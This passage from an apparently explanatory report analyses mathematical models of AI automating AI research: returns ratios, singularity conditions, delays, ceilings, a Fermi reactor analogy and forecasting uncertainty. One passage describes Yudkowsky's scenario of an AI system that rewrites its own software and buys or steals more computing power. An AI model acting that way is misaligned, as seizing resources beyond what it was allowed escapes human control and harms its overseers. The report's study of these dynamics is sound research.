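If A is software efficiency, as in the derivation above, then η is 1 and the efficiency condition is r > 1. If this condition fails, the same chips are spread ever more thinly as the number of tasks AI can do grows. Research effort can never exceed total human and AI labour. If that labour grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, progress slows however many tasks AI can do.

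The capability condition concerns the ceiling on research effort, which is the human workforce multiplied by the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). The ceiling rises by μ/(1 − σ) per cent for each 1 per cent rise in technology, and μ/(1 − σ) must also exceed β. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, each newly automated task raises the ceiling less, so capability has to improve faster.

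Tadepalli divides each margin's growth, allowing for λ and σ, by the difficulty β to get an efficiency return and a capability return. In the long run, the growth exponent is 1 + β(r* − 1), where r* is the smaller of the two returns. Rapid progress on one margin therefore cannot compensate for slow progress on the other. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

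The capability condition assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero. If 1 per cent of research tasks stayed with people permanently, perhaps because no AI system learned to choose worthwhile problems, the ceiling with σ = ½ would stop rising at 10,000 times the human workforce, and there would be no singularity. Tadepalli ties the human-only share to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, which researchers already measure in skilled human working time. On the paper's estimates, each doubling of that length should automate about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. Anthropic staff have sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. Such ratings could test this prediction, but the staff have published only totals. The model also omits the computing power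 needed for training and experiments, so a system could meet both conditions and still face the bottlenecks described above.

### Several sectors at once

So far, only software improves. Better chips also increase the supply of AI labour, and AI can help to design them. If the amount of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and that labour does the research in both sectors, the combined returns ratio is the sum of the two sectors' ratios. Suppose each is 0.6, so that neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone. A doubling of AI labour then produces 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.6 of a doubling in chip performance, which together make 1.2 doublings of AI labour and put the combined system above the threshold.

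This works only if the links form a loop. If better software sped up chip research but better chips didn't speed up software research, at least one of the sectors would have to pass the threshold by itself.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, generalise this to a network of research sectors. They collect the links in a matrix, where each entry gives the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in one stock speeds up the growth of another. Growth accelerates by itself when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one. With only software and chips, this means the two returns ratios must add up to more than one.

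Their model also has an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. As in Christiano's argument about machines that build more machines, this lowers the threshold because an input that had been fixed now grows with everything else. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated quickly enough.

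Cunningham and colleagues point out that one economic loop can run without better algorithms. More capable AI earns more money, the money buys more chips for training, and more training makes AI more capable. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Modeling these loops also requires several more elasticities that nobody has measured well, including how much output rises when AI becomes more capable.

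The case for linked sectors holds only if those cross-effects are real. If chip progress depends mainly on building factories and testing materials, extra design work will do little to speed it up, and the returns ratio for chips will be much lower than one measured when factory spending was also growing. If AI design work increased greatly and chip progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the six-year result.

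### A condition for changing exponents

All these models make particular assumptions about how people, AI systems and computing power combine. Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid most of these assumptions by using only elasticities in their condition for a rising growth rate. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The growth rate is rising if a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent, with outside inputs fixed. In a power law that elasticity is the growth exponent, so the condition is the familiar one that the exponent exceeds 1, but it also applies to curves whose exponent changes along the way.

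In their basic model, A affects dA/dt in two ways. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β to the elasticity as in Jones's equation. More efficient algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by p per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by q per cent, this second route contributes λpq. The sum is greater than one when

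r × p × q > 1

When p and q both equal 1, this is the earlier condition. If r is 1.5 but a 1 per cent rise in capability adds only half a per cent to research effort, the product is 0.75 and the loop is too weak. The scale used for capability does not matter, because stretching it raises p and lowers q in proportion.

The least certain factor is q. In a note accompanying the paper, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model (METR 2026). Surveys of how much AI speeds up engineers do not measure q, which concerns the research added by a further improvement in AI. A randomised trial could measure it by comparing teams that use successive models. It could also be estimated from spending, because under some assumptions q equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI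 researchers, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models relative to more copies. Laboratories have published almost nothing about that share. The paper's rough calibration, based on the available figures, puts the present loop below the threshold.

When the elasticity condition describes a single growing quantity, it is close to a definition, and no observation could refute it. The three-factor version could be wrong, because it assumes that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all contribute to one pool of research effort with the same diminishing returns. Under that assumption, an r estimated from the years when people did the research still applies when AI does it. If AI systems tend to find the kinds of improvement that run out quickly, as some AI researchers suspect, the historical r is too high for automated research.

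The authors think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others, and that this will produce "growth spurts". For example, training a model might require two processes that each use half the computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 per cent. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by half, so overall efficiency can only double. The elasticity may be above one at the start of a spurt, but it falls as the other process comes to use most of the computing power, and the acceleration ends unless AI begins to improve that process too. The authors expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures.

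The product of r, p and q also covers only the capabilities that help with AI research. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up their own improvement, while progress on work that is harder to check stayed slow for lack of data. A would then be on a supercritical path but might have little effect on the rest of the economy for some time.

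## What delays, other equations and ceilings do to the threshold

The singularity at r > 1 comes from a model in which growth follows an exact power law, every improvement speeds up research immediately, and growth never hits a limit. Real AI research may not meet any of these conditions. When Ord and others relax them, nearly every version of the model still has a threshold between slowing and accelerating growth, but many no longer have a singularity.

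### Growth laws other than powers

Suppose that the growth of A depends on its current level through any positive function, dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time that A needs to climb from its starting value A0 to infinity:

T* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

A has a singularity at T* if the integral is finite, and otherwise never reaches infinity. This test is called the Osgood criterion. For the power law, the integral is 1/(εg) when ε is positive and infinite otherwise, as before.

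Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but A never has a singularity because the integral that gives the time to reach infinity is infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A reaches 100, 10,000 and 100 million after one, two and three years, and passes a quadrillion in the fourth year.

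For the growth law A log A, the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use to test for a rising growth rate is 1 + 1/log A (with natural logarithms). It is 1.1 when A is about 22,000 and 1.01 when A is about 10^43. The elasticity exceeds one at every level, but the excess shrinks too quickly to produce a singularity. If the growth law is A(log A)² instead, the excess is twice as large at each level, and there is a singularity.

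Acceleration can be gentler still. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose monthly growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, and so on. A then grows as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although someone who considered only power laws would take this for hyperbolic growth.

It is unclear how seriously to take such laws. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of automated researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this law to a power of A above one because it does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks the range of laws between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that even slightly diminishing returns could push a process out of it.

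That objection applies only to very long runs. Multiplying A log A by A^(−0.01), a very mild form of diminishing returns, eventually makes growth slower than exponential, but the growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 10^43.

### Progress in steps

Differential equations treat feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

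Suppose first that every generation takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. A sixth generation takes it past 10 trillion. The continuous equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A² per year, has a singularity after one year. The stepwise version has none, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any rule for the size of the improvements, as long as the generation time stays above some fixed minimum.

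Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, and that each adds only 1 to A. All the generations together take 24 months. A passes every finite level by then, so this process has a singularity. Yet after ten generations, with about 17 hours left, A has risen only from 1 to 11.

Ord's general result is that a singularity requires both that the generation times have a finite sum and that the improvements add up to infinity. Generation times that halve each time meet the first condition. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they do not meet it. More than 12,000 of these generations fit into the first 10 years, yet their sum eventually exceeds any number of years. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n² of a year, the sum is finite.

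Doubling time can fall while generation time stays fixed. In the first example, the generation time is always a year, but A doubles almost eleven times during the fifth year. Its average doubling time that year is about 34 days, and the doubling time later falls towards zero. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that a singularity lies ahead.

The power law can also be written in this form, with each doubling of A as one generation. A positive ε makes each doubling take less time than the last, so the power law already includes the assumption that the research loop can become arbitrarily short. Solomonoff made this assumption explicitly in his model, for computer hardware. Ord also discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI systems shorten the training of their successors, and he agrees with them that training times would eventually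 reach a minimum.

This considerably weakens the case for a literal singularity, but it weakens the case for very fast growth much less. The process with a fixed generation time grew more than 10 trillionfold in six years, while the one with a singularity grew elevenfold in almost two years.

### Feedback with a fixed delay

Research is not entirely stepwise either. A laboratory can keep finding ideas while it waits for earlier ones to reach the AI systems that do its research. Li and colleagues model this case with a delay, D, between finding an idea and deploying it. The difficulty of further research depends on the current state of the art, A(t), but the supply of automated researchers depends on the software of D months earlier:

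dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

When D is zero, this is the earlier equation with exponent 1 + λ − β. Li and colleagues prove that any positive D rules out a singularity, whatever the value of r. During the next D months, research can use only AI systems built on ideas that already exist. Their number is finite, so A is finite at the end of that period, and the same argument applies to the next period.

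The value r = 1 still matters. Substituting B = A^β into the equation cancels the factor A^(1−β) and leaves

dB/dt = βcB(t−D)^r

If r is below 1, A grows as a power of time, and in the long run that power is the same as without a delay. If r is exactly 1, growth is still exponential but slower than without a delay. With λ = 1, a delay of three months lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 months to about 6.3. If r is above 1, Li and colleagues show that growth is doubly exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in each period of length D. With a delay of three months and their illustrative r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles every 6.4 months, so a quantity that has grown a millionfold will have grown a trillionfold in total 6.4 months later.

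The delay also makes a large difference to dates. With the illustrative ε of 0.39 and a current doubling time of 4.5 months, the equation without a delay has its singularity after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, and A constant before the start, A is only about ten times its starting value by then, while a plain exponential with the same initial growth rate would be at thirteen times. Although r is well above 1, the delayed process takes about 21 months to overtake that exponential. By month 27, it is nearly twice as high as the exponential.

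### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev arrives at the same threshold by asking what happens when a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead grows if the boost to later research outweighs the added difficulty, a comparison that Burtsev writes as a ratio:

R = feedback gain / rate at which progress gets harder

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so both quantities describe the effect of a small proportional improvement. The gain counts only the increase in research productivity that remains after the whole development process. For example, a 1 per cent improvement could raise research productivity by 1.5 per cent, but the laboratory might lose a third of that because it cannot test or integrate all the new work, which leaves a gain of 1. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.9 per cent harder, R is about 1.1, and small leads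 grow.

In Li and colleagues' delayed equation, the gain is λ and the rate of hardening is β, so R is the returns ratio, r. Burtsev's version is more general because both quantities can change as AI improves, so R can cross 1 in either direction.

It is hard to see when R crosses the threshold because a small lead changes very slowly just above and just below it. Suppose that improvements take half a year to feed back into research, and that hardening alone would shrink a lead at a rate of 50 per cent a year. A lead then halves in about 34 years at R = 0.95 and doubles in about 35 years at R = 1.05. Meanwhile, the laboratory may be making rapid progress from its ordinary research, and a graph of that progress would look almost the same in both cases.

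More research spending makes the difference show up sooner, but even with very high spending, a lead grows only by a factor of R in each development cycle. At R = 1.05 and two cycles a year, the lead still takes about seven years to double. Only a shorter cycle or a larger R can shorten that time.

In the simulations, Burtsev assumes that progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches a fixed frontier, which eventually pushes R below one. Without any feedback, AI reaches an assumed level of general intelligence, halfway to the frontier, after 24 years, and an assumed level of superintelligence after 96. The 24-year figure is loosely based on expert surveys, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

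| Strength of feedback | Is R ever above one? | General intelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 24 years | 96 years |
| weak | no | 21.4 years | 74.1 years |
| moderate | briefly | 12.9 years | 24.7 years |
| strong | yes | 4.5 years | 5.0 years |

In the moderate case, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below one well before AI reaches general intelligence. There is no obvious takeoff, but superintelligence arrives about 70 years earlier than it would without feedback. Most of that gain cannot come from the short period above the threshold, because feedback also speeds up progress when R is just below one. In these simulations, the strength of the feedback matters throughout, and there is no abrupt change when R passes one.

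R also depends on whose research is included. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and each one's improvement adds 0.4 to the other's because they learn from each other, then R for the pair is 1.1. In Burtsev's simulation, a group of laboratories that share openly goes from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although none of them could sustain the acceleration alone.

### Fermi's reactor

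A nuclear reactor shows that a process just above its threshold can be slow or violent, depending on its delays. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, a pile of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. Fermi raised k by gradually pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons.

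While k was below 1, each pull of the control rod made the radiation rise and then level off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until he shut the reactor down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the total increase at about 16,000-fold.

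*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives k as 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 rounds of fission, which would have taken a tenth of a second if every neutron had appeared immediately. But about 0.6 per cent of neutrons come from the decay of fission products, seconds or even minutes after the fission. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because the reaction depended on them, the average round took about a tenth of a second instead of less than a ten-thousandth.

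There were thus two thresholds, one at k = 1 and another about 0.65 per cent higher, where the immediate neutrons could sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Above the second, the neutron level would have doubled many times before anyone could react. Fermi stayed between the two because he understood the physics and had calculated where they were.

AI research may have a similar pair. Some improvements feed back quickly, such as a better set of tools for an existing model, and others have to wait for a new training run or a new chip factory. Li and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover a system with an additional, undelayed channel. Adding one to their equation shows what changes. Let undelayed improvements contribute λ₁ to the returns on research effort and delayed ones λ₂:

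- If λ₁ + λ₂ is below β, growth keeps slowing.
- If λ₁ + λ₂ is above β but λ₁ is not, growth accelerates without a singularity, and the delay limits its pace.
- If λ₁ alone is above β, the singularity comes back.

Suppose β is 1 and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.6. The total is above the threshold, but the fast channel alone is below it. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by 1.5 over each delay period. This factor grows without limit as λ₁ approaches 1. If all the feedback in this example were delayed, the factor would be 1.2.

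Much of the disagreement about fast takeoff concerns the second threshold. Yudkowsky describes an AI system that rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. He calls such a system "prompt critical". Ord doubts that the fastest loops could go far by themselves. An AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own tools would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. An experiment could test this by letting agents improve everything except the model and measuring how soon their progress stops.

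The comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky says he does not intend it as an argument by analogy. Neutrons are interchangeable, but every software improvement has to be new, as he pointed out in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). The thresholds also differ, because the reaction in a reactor below k = 1 does not grow at all, whereas an AI laboratory below R = 1 can keep making progress and only the effects of each extra improvement fade.

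### Ceilings and floors

Every version so far allows A to grow forever. The usual way to add a ceiling is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where K is the highest level A can reach. This factor is close to 1 while A is far below K, and it falls to zero as A approaches K. Applied to exponential growth, it gives the S-shaped logistic curve.

A ceiling removes the singularity, and the size of its other effects depends on its height. The table uses the same illustrative values as the example with a delay, so without a ceiling the singularity would again come after 16.7 months.

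| Ceiling, relative to the start | Shortest doubling time | A reaches half the ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 1,000 times | 3 weeks | 15.8 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.4 days | 16.6 months |

With the lowest ceiling, growth hardly accelerates, and A follows something close to an ordinary logistic curve. With the highest, A follows the hyperbola almost to the end, and T* is very close to the date of fastest growth. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* makes the same point with a bullet, which has a maximum speed but can still pierce skin.

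Nobody knows how high the ceiling is for AI. Ord lists several candidates, including the limits of intelligence itself, silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Many apply only to a particular technology. Burtsev accordingly treats the frontier in his model as local, meaning that a new architecture could raise it and start another period of acceleration, which would also end.

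Other limits restrict the speed of growth instead of the level. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) consider several limits, including electrical power. If each unit of improvement needs some minimum amount of energy and the power supply is capped, then dA/dt has a maximum, the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite and a singularity is impossible. They propose controls that would keep the integral infinite. That alone is weak reassurance, because the integral is also infinite for f(A) = A log A, which gives faster-than-exponential growth. Their stricter controls would also keep capability below a set level.

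Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is especially likely. A loop of AI research takes seconds for redesigning an agent's tools, months for improving pre-training, and decades for developing a new way of making chips. AI might shorten each loop a great deal, but probably not to zero.

Suppose each generation doubles A, and generation times run 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months before reaching a floor of one month. Without the floor, A would reach a singularity after 24 months. With the floor, A is 32 times its starting value at that date and then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold in the following year. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth after the floor would be linear.

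Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of four phases:

0. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises.
2. Generation times reach their floor, and A grows exponentially at a much faster pace.
3. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Only phase 1 is faster than exponential, and even there the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the early part of phase 1 would predict a singularity that does not occur. The sequence assumes the ceiling is far away. If A reached the ceiling while generation times were still falling, there would be no phase 2.

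### What carries over from the power law

| Version of the model | r below 1 | r = 1 | r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | power of time | exponential | singularity |
| With a fixed delay | same power of time | slower exponential | double exponential |
| With a floor on generation time | power of time | exponential | acceleration, then a faster exponential |
| With a ceiling | slowing growth, then a plateau | logistic curve | acceleration, then a plateau |

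In every row, r = 1 separates growth that slows from growth that speeds up, at least at first. Only the first row has a singularity, so the threshold is much more robust than the singularity. Close to the threshold, growth is also about the same on either side for a time that depends on how fast it is. But when r is above 1, the rows differ enormously in how far growth accelerates, and r does not determine which row applies.

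Under a high ceiling, the singularity date, T*, remains a good guide to when growth is fastest. But in the example above, a delay of three months made T* useless, because A had grown only tenfold by that date. Forecasts of fast growth therefore need an estimate of the generation time as well as the exponent. Ord suggests that regulators could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

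## What an uncertain exponent does to a forecast

Nobody knows the growth exponent precisely, so a forecaster has to use a range of values for ε. If that range reaches zero, the average date and the expected level of A can become infinite, but other summaries of the forecast, such as the median, still work.

### Errors in ε

In T* = 1/(εg), a 10 per cent error in ε matters as much as a 10 per cent error in g. But researchers can estimate g from a record of recent progress, while ε is the difference between λ and β. A modest error in either can cause a large percentage error in ε. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their illustrations, which makes ε 0.39 and puts the singularity 16.7 months away. If λ were 10 per cent lower, at 1.26, ε would fall by more than a third, to 0.25, and the singularity would be 26 months away.

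An error of a given size in ε also shifts the date further when ε is small. A small error e moves T* by about e/(ε²g), so halving ε quadruples the shift. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.05 in either direction, with g at 0.154 a month.

| Central ε | T* at the central value | T* if ε is 0.05 lower | T* if ε is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 16.7 months | 19.1 months | 14.8 months |
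| 0.1 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.04 | 13.5 years | never | 6.0 years |

Lower values of ε delay the date by more than higher values bring it forward. Around ε = 0.1, the higher value brings the date forward by less than two years, and the lower one delays it by more than five. In the bottom row, the range of ε includes zero, so there is no latest date.

### Why the average date is infinite

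One might hope to avoid "never" by assuming that ε is positive and averaging over the dates that remain. This doesn't work either. When ε is positive, T* is later than t exactly when ε is smaller than 1/(gt), so

P(T* > t, given ε > 0) = P(0 < ε < 1/(gt)) / P(ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (P(ε > 0) × gt)

Here π(0) is the forecaster's probability density for ε at zero. As t grows, the interval from 0 to 1/(gt) narrows in proportion to 1/t, so the probability of a date beyond t falls at the same rate. This is much slower than the decline in a normal distribution, which has almost no probability more than a few standard deviations from its centre.

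If ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and g is 0.154 a month, the median wait for a singularity is 26 months. The chance of waiting more than 10.8 years is 10 per cent, more than 108 years 1 per cent, and more than 1,080 years 0.1 per cent. If the forecaster counts every wait beyond 10.8 years as 10.8 years, the average is 43 months. Each tenfold increase in this cut-off adds about 30 months to the average, because a wait ten times longer is a tenth as likely. The average is therefore 73 months with a cut-off of 108 years and 103 months with a cut-off of 1,080 years. Without a cut-off, the average is infinite, even though a singularity is certain.

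The expected wait is infinite, but half of the probability is still on dates within 26 months. In a simulation, the average wait would never settle, because occasionally a draw of ε very close to zero would outweigh thousands of earlier ones.

The result depends on π(0) being positive. If the forecaster were certain that ε was at least 0.1, T* could not be later than 65 months, so its average would be finite. The average would also be finite if the density fell to zero in proportion to ε. But no known mechanism keeps λ and β apart, so a forecaster who thinks either could be larger has little reason to rule out their being nearly equal.

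### A worked example

Li and colleagues do the calculation with a published estimate of r, based on studies of research productivity, that has a 90 per cent credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. They assume that r has a log-normal distribution matching this interval, which means that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. They fix β at 1.01 and g at 0.154 a month.

Under these assumptions, there is a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it is more than five years away and a 7 per cent chance that it is more than ten. The 1/t rule is already accurate at these dates, giving 7.2 per cent for ten years when the exact figure is 7.4.

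The median of 17.3 months leaves out the 26 per cent of cases in which r is below 1 and a singularity never happens. Counting those cases as later than any date raises the median to 27 months, which is when a singularity becomes more likely than not to have happened.

The paper warns that its numbers check the calculation but do not validate the assumed distribution or the interval behind it, and that they are not forecasts of AI development. Changing β alone moves the dates considerably. At the central estimate of r, 1.386, a β of 1.01 implies a λ of 1.40, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model. Lowering β to 0.72 brings λ down to 1. This leaves the distribution of r and the 74 per cent unchanged but makes every date 40 per cent later, so the conditional median rises from 17 months to 24.

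### Chance in the timing of discoveries

Even someone who knew ε exactly could not name the date, because discoveries arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues model this by replacing the smooth curve with steps. Each step multiplies A by a fixed factor and comes after a random wait. The wait is exponentially distributed, like the time until a radioactive atom decays, so having already waited a month does not shorten the expected remaining wait. The average wait is proportional to A^(−ε), so it shortens as A grows if ε is positive.

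If each improvement doubles A and ε is 0.39, the average waits for successive improvements are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. They add up to 19 months, but any particular history may be faster or slower. In this model the threshold is still r = 1 whatever the size of the improvements. A singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

The spread of dates depends heavily on that size. In the table, ε is 0.39 and the initial growth rate of log A is the same in every row.

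| Each improvement raises A by | Average date | Middle 90 per cent of dates | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | about 1 in 8 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel when there are many small improvements, but when there are a few large ones, the date depends mainly on the first waits, which are the longest. When each improvement is a doubling, the first wait makes up 24 per cent of the average total wait but 42 per cent of the variance in that total.

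Random timing and uncertainty about ε produce very different distributions. If timing is random but r is known to be 1.386, and each improvement is a doubling, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. In the worked example, where r is uncertain and timing is not random, the chance was 15 per cent. The random model has a finite average date for any fixed positive ε, so the infinite average comes entirely from not knowing how close ε is to zero.

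Better measurements of ε would thin out the long tail, but they would not remove the randomness in timing, which in this model stays the same size relative to the time remaining. With doublings, the average time to the singularity is always 4.2 times the current average wait, and the middle 90 per cent of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. An average wait of one month therefore still leaves a range of about two to seven months. Li and colleagues use this to work out when preparations would have to begin. A response that takes a year, and that has to be ready in time with 95 per cent probability, must start while the average wait is at least 5.6 months. In their example, the average wait is only 4.5 months at the start, so it is already too late to begin such a response.

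These spreads assume that the waits are independent. If a shortage of chips held up several discoveries at once, the slow outcomes would be slower. Mixing improvements of different sizes also widens the spread, and the authors prove that, for a given average date, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. No one knows what size to use, because AI progress does not come in countable units. It might look like thousands of small engineering gains, or a handful of new methods with small refinements in between.

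### The expected level of A

The expected level of A at a future date, which forecasters often ask for, is useless if A might reach a singularity by then. It is the sum of each possible level multiplied by its probability, so any positive probability of an infinite level makes it infinite. Taking the logarithm first does not help, because the logarithm of an infinite level is also infinite.

In the random-timing model, the expected level of A is infinite at any future date, even tomorrow, because every wait could be very short, which gives some chance of a singularity before then. With improvements of 1 per cent, the chance of a singularity within a year is about 1 in 8 trillion, but that is enough to make the expected level of A a year from now infinite.

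A modeller can make the expected rise finite by adding a ceiling, but then the ceiling largely determines the expected rise. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that A reaches its ceiling by next year, and that otherwise it rises about tenfold. With a ceiling of a million times the present level, the expected rise is about ten-thousandfold. With a ceiling of a trillion times the present level, it is about ten-billionfold. The most likely rise is about tenfold in both cases.

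The expected level can be infinite even after we drop the cases in which the singularity has already happened. If ε has a continuous distribution, some of the remaining curves are arbitrarily close to their singularities. The fraction of T* still to run is x = 1 − εgt. When x is close to zero, A is roughly A0 times x^(−gt), and the average of this power over small values of x is infinite once gt reaches 1, which takes 6.5 months at the growth rate used here. For forecasts beyond that point, the expected level among the remaining cases is infinite, provided that a singularity at the forecast date is possible.

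### Dates for finite targets

The difficulty comes from asking about infinity. The time that A takes to rise by a finite factor M follows from the solution of the growth equation:

t = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (εg)

For ε = 0, the time to grow by a factor of M is ln M/g, the usual result for exponential growth. The table gives these times in months, again with g = 0.154.

| ε | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Singularity |
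|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 24 | 230 | 3,625 | never |
| −0.1 | 17 | 65 | 194 | never |
| 0 | 15 | 45 | 90 | never |
| 0.1 | 13 | 32 | 49 | 65 |
| 0.39 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.7 |

The time A takes to grow a thousandfold changes smoothly as ε passes zero, as does the level of A at a fixed date. For small ε, this time is close to (ln M/g)(1 − ε ln M/2), with M = 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in ε near zero moves the thousandfold date by about a month and a half.

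Larger improvements are harder to date. A small error in ε shifts the forecast date by an amount that grows with the square of ln M, so the shift is four times as large for a millionfold rise as for a thousandfold one. At ε = −0.39 the millionfold rise takes about 300 years, compared with less than a year and a half at ε = 0.39. A forecaster with a wide range for ε can still make a useful forecast for a tenfold improvement, but a much less useful one for a millionfold improvement.

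In the bottom row, by contrast, the second thousandfold increase in A takes only about a month, and all growth after that takes less than three days. If ε is well above zero, the choice of large target therefore hardly affects the forecast.

### The seventeen-month calculation

Li and colleagues took their equation and central values from a working paper by Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a summary of that paper, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which does not require progress to become infinite.

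The paper's best-known number is also about a finite milestone. Dong (2026), in *“AI Godfather” Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a Chinese press account, reports that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI does all the research and the returns to research stay at their past level.

In Li and colleagues' reconstruction of the arithmetic, the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to ε = 0.39. Nine doublings take 17.3 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If improvements arrive as doublings at random times, this total is an average, and the staircase model gives the spread around it. The median in the worked example is also 17.3 months, but only by coincidence, since it is the time to the singularity itself and is calculated from a whole distribution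 of r.

A target for the *speed* of progress still has the problem at the threshold, however. The growth rate is g/(1 − εgt), so it reaches ten times its starting value at nine-tenths of T* if ε is positive, and never does if ε is zero or negative. In the smooth equation with g at 0.154 a month, this takes 15 months at ε = 0.39, by which time A has risen about 370-fold. At ε = 0.1 it takes 58 months, and A rises ten-billionfold. The assumption of a constant exponent would be very hard to defend long before A had grown that much.

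According to Dong, the paper's central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the field of AI research. With β at 1.01, the tenfold speed-up would take 29 months at the low end of that range and 6 months at the high end. The log-normal distribution in the worked example gives a 42 per cent chance of reaching it within 18 months and a 26 per cent chance of never reaching it. Seventeen months is a reasonable forecast if the central estimate is right, but that doesn't make it the most likely date, or one that is accurate to within a few months.

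### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate software progress after AI has taken over AI research, with computing power held constant. They draw four parameters at random for each run rather than forecast a single date.

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
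| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Percentage rise in the pace of progress from 1% more AI labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |

In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so ε in this report's notation is p(1 − 1/r). The value of r already accounts for the fixed supply of computing power for experiments. It falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so every run eventually slows down and none has a singularity.

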